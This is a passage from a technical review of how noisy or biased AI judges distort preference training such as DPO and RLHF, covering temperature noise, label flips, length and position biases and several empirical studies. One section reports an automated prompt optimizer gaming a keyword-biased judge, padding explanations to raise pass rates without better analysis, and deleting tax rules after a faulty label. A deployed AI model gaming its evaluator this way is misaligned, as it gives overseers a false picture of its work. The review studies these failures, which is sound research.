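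Gao and colleagues consider short-sightedness, skipping and ties unrealistic for text. They keep the temperature model and random mistakes, and add a third model that imitates a reward model misjudging quality by adding a normally distributed error to each answer's reward. A real reward model would make the same error each time it scored the same answer. But in the simulation the errors on different answers are independent, and none of the three simulated judges has a general preference for long or confident answers. Their training experiment therefore measures how much errors without a pattern harm training.

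### Why more data does not fix a repeated error

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6. One answer is "102". The other shows the multiplication in several neat steps but gets 112. A judge that favors detailed answers gives the longer answer a logit 1 higher than the correct one. Near temperature zero, the judge is perfectly consistent and chooses the wrong answer every time. It chooses the right answer in 27% of draws at T = 1 and 42% at T = 3. Raising the temperature makes the judge more accurate on this pair, but its accuracy stays below 50% at every temperature.

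How a judge's errors affect a whole dataset depends on whether they share a pattern. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer has a noise rate of 30%. A judge that picks the better answer with probability 0.7 on every pair, independently each time, has the same noise rate, so agreement with the correct labels alone cannot distinguish the two.

The two judges differ on pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The random judge labels 70% of these correctly. A learner that followed the majority of the labels on such pairs would draw the wrong conclusion 30% of the time from one pair, 8% of the time from 11 pairs, and less than 0.01% of the time from 101 pairs. The judge that favors length mislabels all of these pairs, so each additional pair strengthens the evidence for the wrong rule.

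An isolated misjudgment falls between these cases. Asking the same judge again does not correct it, but the judge's labels on other pairs can outweigh it if its mistakes there are not all in the same direction.

### Position, length, style and missing knowledge

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases. The test was hard, because people would sometimes struggle to tell the answers apart too.

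How much position bias distorts training depends on how the developer orders the answers. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first answer produces random labels, which carry no information about quality but don't teach the model any particular rule. If one model's answers always come first, the same judge's labels train the new model to imitate that model. Randomizing the order doesn't correct biases about length or style, because those are properties of the answers themselves.

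To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's answers and measured how far its score from an AI judge fell. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96% and extreme concision by 63%, but changing an important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. Some of the penalty for concision may be fair, since heavy compression can remove useful detail, but a factual error should matter more than tone. Feuer and colleagues also found that a judge's style ratings almost perfectly predicted its overall scores for different models. This is weaker evidence, because the same judge gave both ratings and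 its overall impression may have influenced its style ratings.

A judge may also lack the knowledge or attention to spot a mistake. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with math questions, but in only 3 when it first solved the problem itself and was then given its solution as a reference. Zheng and colleagues found that it could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it.

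These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the exact rates probably do not apply to current models, but similar errors still occur. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, used a model family released in 2026 to rate software. The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained passwords and silently discarded every error message, and praised the error handling as defensive. It also gave a service that never released the memory it used 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1.

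Two studies support the claim that lowering a judge's temperature does not remove such errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores from 11 AI judges at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. But each judge's average severity, its tendency to score too low or too high, changed by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging more runs therefore "sharpens a biased estimate". Severity alone would not harm preference data, because it shifts both scores in a pair equally. However, correcting for severity did not close the gap with human raters, so the judges also made other errors.

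*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often two Qwen3 judges contradicted themselves on the same pair. For the smaller judge, the instability score on a set of hard questions was between 0.378 and 0.379 at all five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. For the larger judge, it ranged from 0.405 to 0.415. If sampling had caused most of these contradictions, the scores should have risen with temperature.

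### When optimization finds the judge's weakness

A repeated error becomes more harmful when a system can search for it. Wahi describes several months of running agents that reviewed contracts and other documents. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions and kept the versions that scored best. For some tasks, part of the score came from an AI judge that compared an agent's explanation with a human reviewer's.

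This judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimization produced an instruction for the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. The optimizer arrived at this instruction without being directed to the keywords, because adding them was an easier way to raise the score than improving the analysis.

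A repeated labelling error caused similar damage. A software fault had marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant, so an agent lost points for correctly reporting the missing clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Random errors would have penalized correct reports on some contracts and rewarded them on others, which would have made the optimizer less likely to remove the rules.

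Wahi tried to correct the judge by changing its instructions, but this achieved little. The judge's score exactly matched the reference score for 25 of 54 software projects at the start, and for 23 to 25 after each of four rewrites. Having the judge give reasons before its score raised the number to 28. Most of the reference scores came from another AI model that the developers had tuned to match human ratings.

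The report is one engineer's account, and the document-review tasks with judged explanations had at most 19 test cases each. But the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% is too large to be chance, since repeated runs usually differed by no more than one case. The optimizer changed prompts rather than model weights. Its closest parallel in preference training is online DPO, because a model trained with offline DPO can still learn the judge's preferences from stored pairs but cannot try new ways to exploit the judge.

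### Agreement overall and within a prompt

The label on a preference pair depends only on how the judge ranks two answers to the same prompt. Many checks of a judge also reward it for recognizing which prompts tend to get good answers, which is easier. Landesberg (2026) separates these two skills in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

GPT-5, at temperature 0, scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores supplied with the data was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. To obtain the second figure, Landesberg splits each score into an average for the prompt and a deviation for the individual answer:

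$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + e_{x,i} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad S_{x,1} - S_{x,2} = e_{x,1} - e_{x,2}$$

Here S is the score of answer i to prompt x, μ is the prompt's average and e is the answer's deviation from it. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels the average, just as Z(x) cancels in the derivation of DPO. Suppose the reference scores are 0.9 and 0.8 for two answers to an easy prompt, and 0.3 and 0.2 for two answers to a hard one. A judge that scores these answers 80, 85, 30 and 35 has a correlation of 0.97 with the reference but puts both pairs in the wrong order.

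In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so ranking answers to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. When Landesberg used the judge to pick the best of the four answers, its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

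Ties are a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt received equal scores 67% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the judge ranks 55% of pairs correctly, which is a noise rate of 45% at temperature zero. A developer who discards the ties keeps only a third of the pairs, and about 32% of those are in the wrong order.

Direct comparison recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised accuracy from 61% to 81%, counting ties as half right. These figures include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, but direct comparison was still right 78.5% of the time on pairs that the separate scores tied and the reference did not. However, it did worse than separate scores in a stricter test that compared all four answers with one another and accounted for the cost.

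Easy pairs can also make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at ranking similar answers. Preference data often consists of several answers from one model, which tend to be similar. In a pilot that used such answers to 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement over random choices. That figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

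Landesberg trained no models and presents the connection to RLHF and DPO as an analogy. The arithmetic of the pair label applies directly to them, but the size of the effect does not carry over directly to a trained model. The weakness also varies widely between judges. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19%.

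## What training learns from noisy verdicts

Suppose a judge labels the same pair of answers many times and prefers answer 1 in a share p of its verdicts. The DPO loss depends on this pair only through the margin m = β[s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)], which is the gap between the rewards that the model implies for the two answers. The average loss over the judge's labels is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

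The loss has slope σ(m) − p in the margin m, so it is lowest where σ(m) = p, or m = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds of the label. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a whole population of pairs. It shows that if nothing limits what the model can represent, the loss is lowest when the margin on almost every pair equals the log-odds of its label. The effect of a noisy judge therefore depends on how the noise changes the log-odds.

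### A warmer judge acts like a larger β

The judge that Gao and colleagues simulate prefers answer 1 with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/γ). The log-odds of that verdict are (r₁ − r₂)/γ. Setting the margin equal to this value and dividing by β gives

$$s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2) = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta\gamma} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/(\beta\gamma)}$$

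When the judge samples at temperature γ, the term e^(r/β) in the formula for the best model becomes e^(r/(γβ)), so the judge's temperature multiplies β. Doubling γ has the same effect as doubling β, and keeps the trained model closer to its reference. RLHF gives the same result in two steps, because the reward model learns r/γ and the reinforcement-learning step divides it by β.

The table shows what happens to a pair with a reward gap of 1 when β = 0.5. The figures in the last column are for a reference model that was equally likely to write either answer, and they include only the cases in which the trained model writes one of the two.

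| γ | Labels for the better answer | Learned log-ratio, s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) | Trained model writes the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 62% | 1 | 73% |

At γ = 2, 38% of the labels are wrong, but DPO still learns the right order, only less strongly. Halving β to 0.25 restores the log-ratio of 2. The same change works for every pair because the formula depends on β and γ only through their product.

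Gao and colleagues needed γ = 0.9 to produce 20% wrong labels on the Reddit summaries, and γ = 3.9 to produce 40%. Keeping βγ constant between these two judges would mean lowering β from 0.5 to about 0.12. Gao and colleagues tried raising β to counter noise, but this did not help, and it is the wrong direction for this kind of judge.

A developer rarely knows γ and cannot infer it from the labels, which depend only on r/γ. On the Anthropic dialogues, γ = 0.53 was already enough to make 20% of the labels wrong, presumably because the gold reward model gave the answers more similar scores. The developer therefore has to find the right β by testing the trained model.

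### Uniform flips limit the margin

Now suppose that the errors have nothing to do with how close the answers are. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model a judge whose verdict follows Bradley-Terry but then flips with a fixed probability ε. Answer 1 wins if the judge prefers it and no flip occurs, or if the judge prefers answer 2 and a flip does occur:

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_1-r_2) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(r_2-r_1) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

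If a fraction ε of verdicts flip at random, the probability p that the higher-reward response wins the recorded verdict cannot exceed 1 − ε, however large the reward gap. The learned margin matches the log-odds of p, so it cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 at 10% flips, 1.4 at 20% and 0.4 at 40%.

The comparison below uses a judge with 10% uniform flips and a judge with γ = 1.29, chosen so that both give the same margin at a reward gap of 1.

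| Reward gap | Margin with γ = 1 and no flips | Margin with γ = 1.29 | Margin with γ = 1 and 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.66 | 2.18 |

The warmer judge shrinks every margin by the same factor, so adjusting β can reverse the effect. Uniform flips remove about a fifth of the margin on close pairs but almost two thirds on a pair with a gap of 6. Lowering β increases the log-ratios of all pairs in proportion, so it can't correct this uneven loss. Flips reduce the largest margin in the table from six times the margin at a gap of 1 to 2.8 times, whatever the value of β. The trained model keeps the right order but distinguishes much less between a good answer and an excellent one.

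The ceiling holds exactly only when a prompt has two answers. The model assigns each answer a single implied reward, so with three answers, the margin between the best and the worst must equal the sum of the margins between adjacent answers. For example, if the true rewards are 6, 3 and 0 and 10% of verdicts are flipped, the log-odds are 1.83 for each adjacent pair and 2.18 for the best against the worst. No set of implied rewards fits all three numbers, because the two adjacent margins add up to 3.67. If the three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when the margin is 1.46 for each adjacent pair and 2.92 between the best and the worst, which is above the ceiling of 2.2 but still less than half of the true 6.

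Wills and colleagues study this kind of misfit in general. Their measure, triangle-curl, adds up the log-odds around each triangle of answers, squares the sum and averages over triangles. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, so it stays at zero if a judge differs from Bradley-Terry only in its temperature, but uniform flips generally make it positive. They also prove that a larger network cannot remove the extra loss from this misfit if the label probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

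### How many more labels a noisy judge needs

The results so far assume unlimited data. With a limited number of labels, noise can also make the wrong answer win by chance.

Without flips, the better answer's average lead is 2p − 1 as a share of the labels. Uniform flips shrink this lead to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). The random scatter in the average of n labels falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to make up for the smaller lead. This is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

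These factors are most accurate for close pairs. For a reward gap of 1, they rise to about 3.3 with 20% flips and 32 with 40%, because the flips also add scatter to labels that were fairly consistent before. At this gap, a majority vote needs roughly 10 labels to be right 95% of the time with no flips, 32 with 20% flips and more than 300 with 40%.

The labels need not all belong to one pair. If the model learns a rule such as "answers that cite the post accurately are better", every pair to which the rule applies counts as a vote. Chowdhury and colleagues obtain the same factor for a whole trained model. They bound its error by a constant times

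$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping the bound constant while ε rises requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof covers a simplified model that is linear in fixed features, and a version of DPO whose loss corrects for a known flip rate. For standard DPO the bias from the flips comes on top.

Temperature noise also increases the number of labels needed for a given precision, and changing β cannot fix this. For example, with 100 labels on a pair with a reward gap of 1, setting γ = 1 and β = 0.5 gives a DPO log-ratio that averages about 2, with a standard error of 0.45. Raising γ to 2 and lowering β to 0.25 keeps the average at about 2 but raises the standard error to 0.83, because the smaller β magnifies the random errors along with the signal. Matching the cooler judge's precision would take more than three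 times as many labels from the warmer judge.

### Why one wrong label can outweigh many right ones

The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the model's current margin in favor of the labelled winner. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of m, a correct label has weight σ(−m) and a flipped label has weight σ(m), which is eᵐ times as large.

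| Margin for the better answer | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Correct labels needed to balance one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

At the start of training all margins are zero, and a wrong label moves the margin as much as a right one. With 10% of labels flipped, right labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the margin grows in the right direction. As it grows, each right label has less effect and each wrong label has more. At a margin of 2.2, one wrong label cancels nine right ones, and the margin stops growing. This is the ceiling of log((1 − ε)/ε) again, with ε = 0.1.

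A flip on a clear-cut pair therefore does more damage than a flip on a close one, where the model's margin is small and the weight stays near one half. At the same flip rate, random mistakes flip more clear-cut pairs than temperature does.

Right and wrong labels can balance only if they act on the same margin. A typical dataset has one label per pair, so a flipped label can be countered only by correct labels on similar pairs. If the model doesn't treat any other pairs as similar, nothing prevents it from memorizing the flipped label. The pair's weight falls only once the model has learned to rank it wrongly.

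### The case against a perfectly cold judge

All this suggests that the judge's temperature should be as low as possible. There are two arguments against that.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair on which every label favors the same answer. Then p = 1, the log-odds are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The best model therefore gives the rejected answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the term that should keep the model close to its reference no longer has any effect. The formula with e^(r/(βγ)) gives the same result as γ approaches zero. At γ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, a reward gap of only 0.1 gives a log-ratio of 20, which multiplies the odds of the better answer by almost 500 million.

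Even well before that extreme, using log-odds leads to strange priorities. DPO gives equal value to raising the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 73% and raising it from 98% to 99.3%, because each adds about 1 to the log-odds.

A warmer judge does not necessarily prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples produce the same problem. Suppose the true preference is 80%. Three independent labels all favor the better answer 51% of the time, and the data then look as if the preference were certain. With only one label, the preference always looks certain. A warm judge that labels each pair once therefore pushes a sufficiently flexible model toward extremes just as a cold judge does, and on some pairs it pushes in the wrong direction. The judge's randomness restrains DPO only if the judge gives contradictory labels to the same pair, or if the model has to treat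 similar pairs with contradictory labels alike.

Real training also stops long before any margin becomes infinite. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a log-ratio of 50, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient is below 0.01. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a partial remedy but prefer IPO, a loss that keeps the target finite. They also suggest that RLHF may suffer less in practice because its reward model tends to underfit all-or-nothing labels, so the rewards remain moderate and the penalty for leaving the reference still constrains the policy. This is more a plausible interpretation of common practice than a demonstrated result.

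The second argument is that a judge's mistakes carry information about how much better one answer is than another. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, consider a learner that can choose which of several judges to ask. Each judge follows the temperature model, with a "rationality" equal to 1/γ. A perfectly rational judge always picks the better answer, even when the difference is tiny, so its verdicts show only which answer is better. A less rational judge makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so how often it errs also indicates the size of the difference.

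Verdicts are most informative about the size of the gap between two answers when the judge's temperature γ is neither very low nor very high. Suppose answer 1 is known to be better, but the gap could be either 0.5 or 1.5. At γ = 0.1, the judge picks answer 1 more than 99% of the time in both cases. At γ = 1, it does so 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 82% if it is 1.5, so a hundred verdicts would usually be enough to identify the correct gap. At γ = 10, the shares are 51% and 54%, and a hundred verdicts provide very little evidence about which gap is correct.

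Barnett and colleagues find that which judge is most informative depends on what the learner already believes. If the learner has no idea which answer is better, or its beliefs about the gap between them are very broad, the most rational judge is the most informative. A less rational judge becomes more useful once the learner is fairly sure which answer is better and only has to learn by how much.

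They tested this in a simulation in which a learner had to estimate how much a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options matter. It could query 21 judges with rationality from 0 to 4, and made 100 queries in each of 100 runs. Choosing the judge expected to be most informative clearly beat always choosing the most rational one. The learner queried highly rational judges first, then less rational ones as its estimates became more certain.

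Every comparison gave the simulated learner information about the same three weights, so it never had to ask about the same two restaurants twice. In that setting, a perfectly rational judge is more informative than the single-pair example implies. Its choices between many different restaurants show how much cleanliness matters relative to spiciness, but they can't show the overall scale of the weights, because doubling them all would leave every choice unchanged. Barnett and colleagues therefore assume that the judges' rationality is neither zero nor infinite when they prove that the learner eventually finds the true weights. In DPO, the overall scale of the rewards matters only in combination with β, which the developer tunes anyway.

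The argument for sampling the judge at a nonzero temperature is therefore weaker for language models than it first appears. With one label per pair, a model can learn the sizes of the preference gaps only by generalizing across pairs, and it is unclear how well a large network does this. Barnett and colleagues' learner is also given each judge's rationality in advance and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, neither of which is true of DPO. And if an AI judge's probabilities are accessible, as they were to Lee and colleagues in the summarization work, the size of its preference can be read from them without any random verdicts.

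A low temperature has another drawback when the judge consistently favors the wrong answer. In the multiplication example, the judge's logit for the long wrong answer was 1 higher than for "102". With β = 0.5 and unlimited labels on that pair, DPO learns a log-ratio of 2 in favor of the wrong answer at a judge temperature of 1, and of 20 at 0.1. Lowering the temperature amplifies all of the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones. Raising β to 5 at the lower temperature would bring the log-ratio back to 2, but it would equally weaken what the model learns from the judge's correct verdicts.

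### When the trained model still ranks new pairs correctly

Whether flips on different pairs cancel out depends on how similar the pairs look to the model. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) use this to derive a guarantee on risk, which they define as the share of new pairs on which the model's implied rewards favor the wrong answer. The guarantee covers both uniform flips and the temperature model.

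The guarantee rests on a simplified picture of the data:

- **Prompts:** The model's internal representations of the prompts lie on a sphere and form two equally large clusters, each concentrated around its own direction.
- **Answers:** Every prompt has the same two possible answers, each a single token. One is right for the first cluster and the other for the second.
- **Errors:** Each label flips independently of the others.
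- **Training:** It stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

Let k stand for how tightly the clusters are concentrated, N for the number of pairs and d for the number of dimensions in the representation. If the two directions are far enough apart, then with high probability the risk stays below a constant times

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,k^2}{5(2+k)}\right) \qquad\text{as long as}\qquad \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

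where C is another constant. The limit on the risk does not contain ε. Up to a certain flip rate, noise therefore leaves the guarantee intact, and more data moves that rate closer to 50%. Solving the second condition for N shows that the number of pairs must grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for a single pair. It also grows as 1/k² when the clusters are diffuse. As ε approaches one half, the average risk rises in a nearly straight line towards 50%.

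The guarantee depends on the assumption that training is limited. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe where the loss leads if training continues indefinitely, whereas Im and Li describe a model that stops early, when all pairs still have similar weights in the gradient and flipped verdicts cancel most easily. The guarantee does not establish how many passes over real data are too many.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which check whether a model endorses particular attitudes. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels and averaged the results over ten runs. One set of statements concerned a willingness to make "acausal trades" and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. The average representations of the two classes were 18.3 units apart in the first set and 5.1 in the second. As the flip rate rose, test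 accuracy began its nearly linear decline sooner in the second set. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the classes more widely and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and tolerated the fewest flips.

The representations fit part of the theory well. Their lengths varied by less than 1%, and they pointed in nearly the same direction as their class average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96. But classifying short statements is much easier to describe in these terms than comparing two long summaries, whose merits may differ in many ways at once. Im and Li also expect a higher risk if the errors fall in the worst possible places than if the flips are independent. A judge with a fixed preference for length would produce errors closer to that worst case.

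Low risk in this sense does not guarantee better writing either, because both answers in a pair can become less likely, as Wills and colleagues note. The probability those answers lose goes to others, which the judge may never have compared.

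## What noisy judges have been measured to cost

Theory predicts how noisy verdicts distort what a model learns, but experiments are needed to measure how much worse the trained model gets. Gao and colleagues ran the main early test. They started with a 770-million-parameter T5 model that had already learned from good examples to summarize Reddit posts or to continue Anthropic's dialogues. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge, and its verdicts were treated as the true order of each pair. The researchers added errors to these verdicts at a chosen rate and trained the T5 model on the resulting labels with DPO. They then counted how often the reward model, without added errors, scored the trained model's answer above the original model's. They repeated each condition five to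 ten times.

They set the noise rate by raising the judge's temperature γ in steps of 0.01 until the judge mislabelled the desired share of 1,000 sampled examples.

| Wrong labels overall | γ, summaries | γ, dialogues | Wrong labels at a reward gap of 1 (summaries) | At a gap of 3 (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.22 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.53 | 25% | 3% |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.06 | 36% | 15% |
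| 40% | 3.9 | 2.45 | 44% | 32% |
| 45% | 8.0 | 4.95 | 47% | 41% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% | 49% |

The last two columns follow from the formula σ(reward gap/γ). As γ rises, the labels on close pairs soon become nearly random, so the noise rate can rise further only if the judge mislabels more of the clearer pairs, which takes a much larger γ. A judge at γ = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, using the reward model's unscaled scores. According to the table, it would mislabel just over 20% of the summary pairs and almost 30% of the dialogue pairs.

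### Small losses up to 30% noise, large ones above 40%

When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's abstract gives only the larger figure, which applies to judges that are already close to guessing. Published noise rates for AI judges on the Reddit summaries are near 22%, well below 30%. The 41% reported for Meta's helpfulness and safety comparisons is just inside the range where the larger drops occurred.

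At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the original more than half the time on both tasks. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won less than half the time, so training had made it worse. DPO still moves the model away from its reference to fit each random label, and those changes can damage the writing even if they have no common direction.

The curve has roughly the shape one would expect from the number of labels that training requires when the judge is noisy. At a noise rate of ε, training requires roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 6 times as many at 30% noise, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. If a fixed set of pairs is larger than necessary to begin with, it is still large enough after the first increases in noise, but it soon becomes too small. Im and Li's theory predicts a similar shape.

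### Why the type of noise made no significant difference

Gao and colleagues repeated the test with their other two simulated judges. One makes random mistakes, and the other misjudges each answer's reward by a normally distributed error. At equal noise rates, the win rates did not differ significantly, so they concluded that the rate of noise matters but its type does not.

This is surprising, because temperature flips fall mainly on pairs where little is at stake. The γ values for the summaries are close to what one would get if the reward gaps followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.2. Under that assumption, at 20% noise:

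- Pairs with a gap below 1 make up about a third of the data. They receive two thirds of the temperature flips but only a third of the random ones.
- Pairs with a gap above 3 make up about a sixth of the data. They receive just over 1% of the temperature flips and a sixth of the random ones.
- The average temperature flip reverses a gap of 0.8, and the average random flip a gap of 1.8.

Temperature flips at a 20% rate should therefore do about as much harm as random flips at 9%, if harm is measured by the reward put in the wrong order. But raising the rate of random flips from 9% to 20% lowers the win rate by only about 10 points or less, so a real advantage for temperature noise could be hard to see in five to ten runs. By the same calculation, 40% temperature flips are equivalent to 34% random flips, and a difference should be easier to detect there.

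Gao and colleagues scored the results by win rate, which may have hidden some of the difference between types of noise. A win counts the same whether the trained model's answer is slightly better or far better, so confusion about close pairs can lower the win rate by turning narrow wins into narrow losses, even though the average quality hardly changes. An average reward might have separated the types of noise more clearly. The types were also less varied than they sound, since the normally distributed errors also flip mainly close pairs, and only the random flips ignored the gap in quality between the two answers.

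*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026), a study of privacy, suggests the opposite. It deliberately flipped labels so that nobody could infer an individual annotator's preferences. For the same privacy guarantee, concentrating the flips on near-ties gave better models than flipping every label with the same probability, both with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 and with Mistral-7B. That fits the idea that flips on close pairs do less harm. However, the two methods did not necessarily flip the same number of labels, and the study trained with KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

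### Regularization failed, and filtering worked only for some noise

Gao and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage. A larger β, which holds the model closer to its reference, generally did not help, and on the summaries it sometimes lowered the win rate further under temperature noise and random flips. A higher dropout rate did significant harm. Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorizing bad examples. It switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network relies less on any one of them.

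Removing doubtful pairs worked better. For each pair, Gao and colleagues computed a confidence, σ(reward gap), from the reward model's true scores and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so this confidence must depend only on the size of the gap, not on the label. A threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs with a gap of at least 1.4.

At that threshold, filtering discarded more than half of the pairs. It still improved the win rate at every noise rate and on both tasks when the noise came from temperature or from normally distributed errors. Under the normal distribution of gaps assumed above, filtering would reduce 20% temperature noise to about 7%. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. At a threshold of 0.99, so few pairs remained that results got worse for every kind of noise.

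A developer could not copy this filter directly, because it takes the gaps from the same reward model that defines the correct labels. Anyone with that model could use it to relabel the data instead. The result mainly shows how much it helps to know which pairs are close. A real judge's confidence is a less reliable guide to this, particularly on pairs it confidently gets wrong.

### A real judge that did best with a large β

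A real judge's errors may follow a pattern, unlike those of simulated judges. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to judge its own solutions to long chains of additions and subtractions. The researchers kept only easy problems that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts, then had it compare the eight solutions in pairs. DPO trained the model to prefer the solution with the most wins over the one with the fewest. The judge ran at temperature 0, so none of its errors came from sampling the verdict.

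The test used 200 harder problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Training | β | Single attempts correct | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 14.6% | 51.0% |
| DPO, self-judged | 0.1 | 5.1% | 26.0% |
| DPO, self-judged | 0.3 | 6.5% | 31.0% |
| DPO, self-judged | 0.5 | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| DPO, self-judged | 2 | 12.8% | 52.0% |
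| DPO, self-judged | 5 | 13.6% | 53.0% |

Training with β = 0.1, the usual default, halved the model's accuracy. Only β = 2 and β = 5 raised accuracy above its level before training, and even the best setting gave lower accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the correct solutions without ranking them.

Hiss and colleagues suspect that a larger β helped here because the self-judge could barely tell the solutions apart, so DPO was learning from nearly arbitrary preferences. Within each problem, the rank correlation between the self-judge and a much stronger judge, Qwen3-30B, averaged only 0.15. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, where a larger β did not help, labels with 20 or 30% noise were still right most of the time. The model therefore gained by moving away from its reference, and a larger β reduced that gain.

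Label noise is probably not the whole explanation, though. Every rejected solution in this experiment was also correct, so training on each pair pushed the model to make some correct arithmetic less likely relative to other correct arithmetic. This would have happened even with a perfect judge. At β = 0.1, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 51.5% to 26%, which looks more like lost ability than a change of style. A very large β would leave the model where it started, at 10.6%. Most of the improvement from 5.1% to 13.6% therefore comes from avoiding damage, and the remaining 3 points are uncertain with only 200 problems. In the simulation, training also did worse than no training in one condition, the one with 50% noise.

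Hiss and colleagues ran a clearer comparison of judges on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The untrained model got 67.8% of single attempts right. After DPO, it scored 75.5% with pairs ranked by Qwen3-30B, 69.3% with pairs it ranked itself and 67.7% with randomly ranked pairs. Using the model as its own judge therefore lost about four fifths of the gain achieved with Qwen3-30B, though it still did slightly better than random ranking. An instruction-tuned version of the model started at 84.3%, and none of the three rankings tried improved its score noticeably when all the solutions were correct, so there was little gain for a bad judge to reduce.

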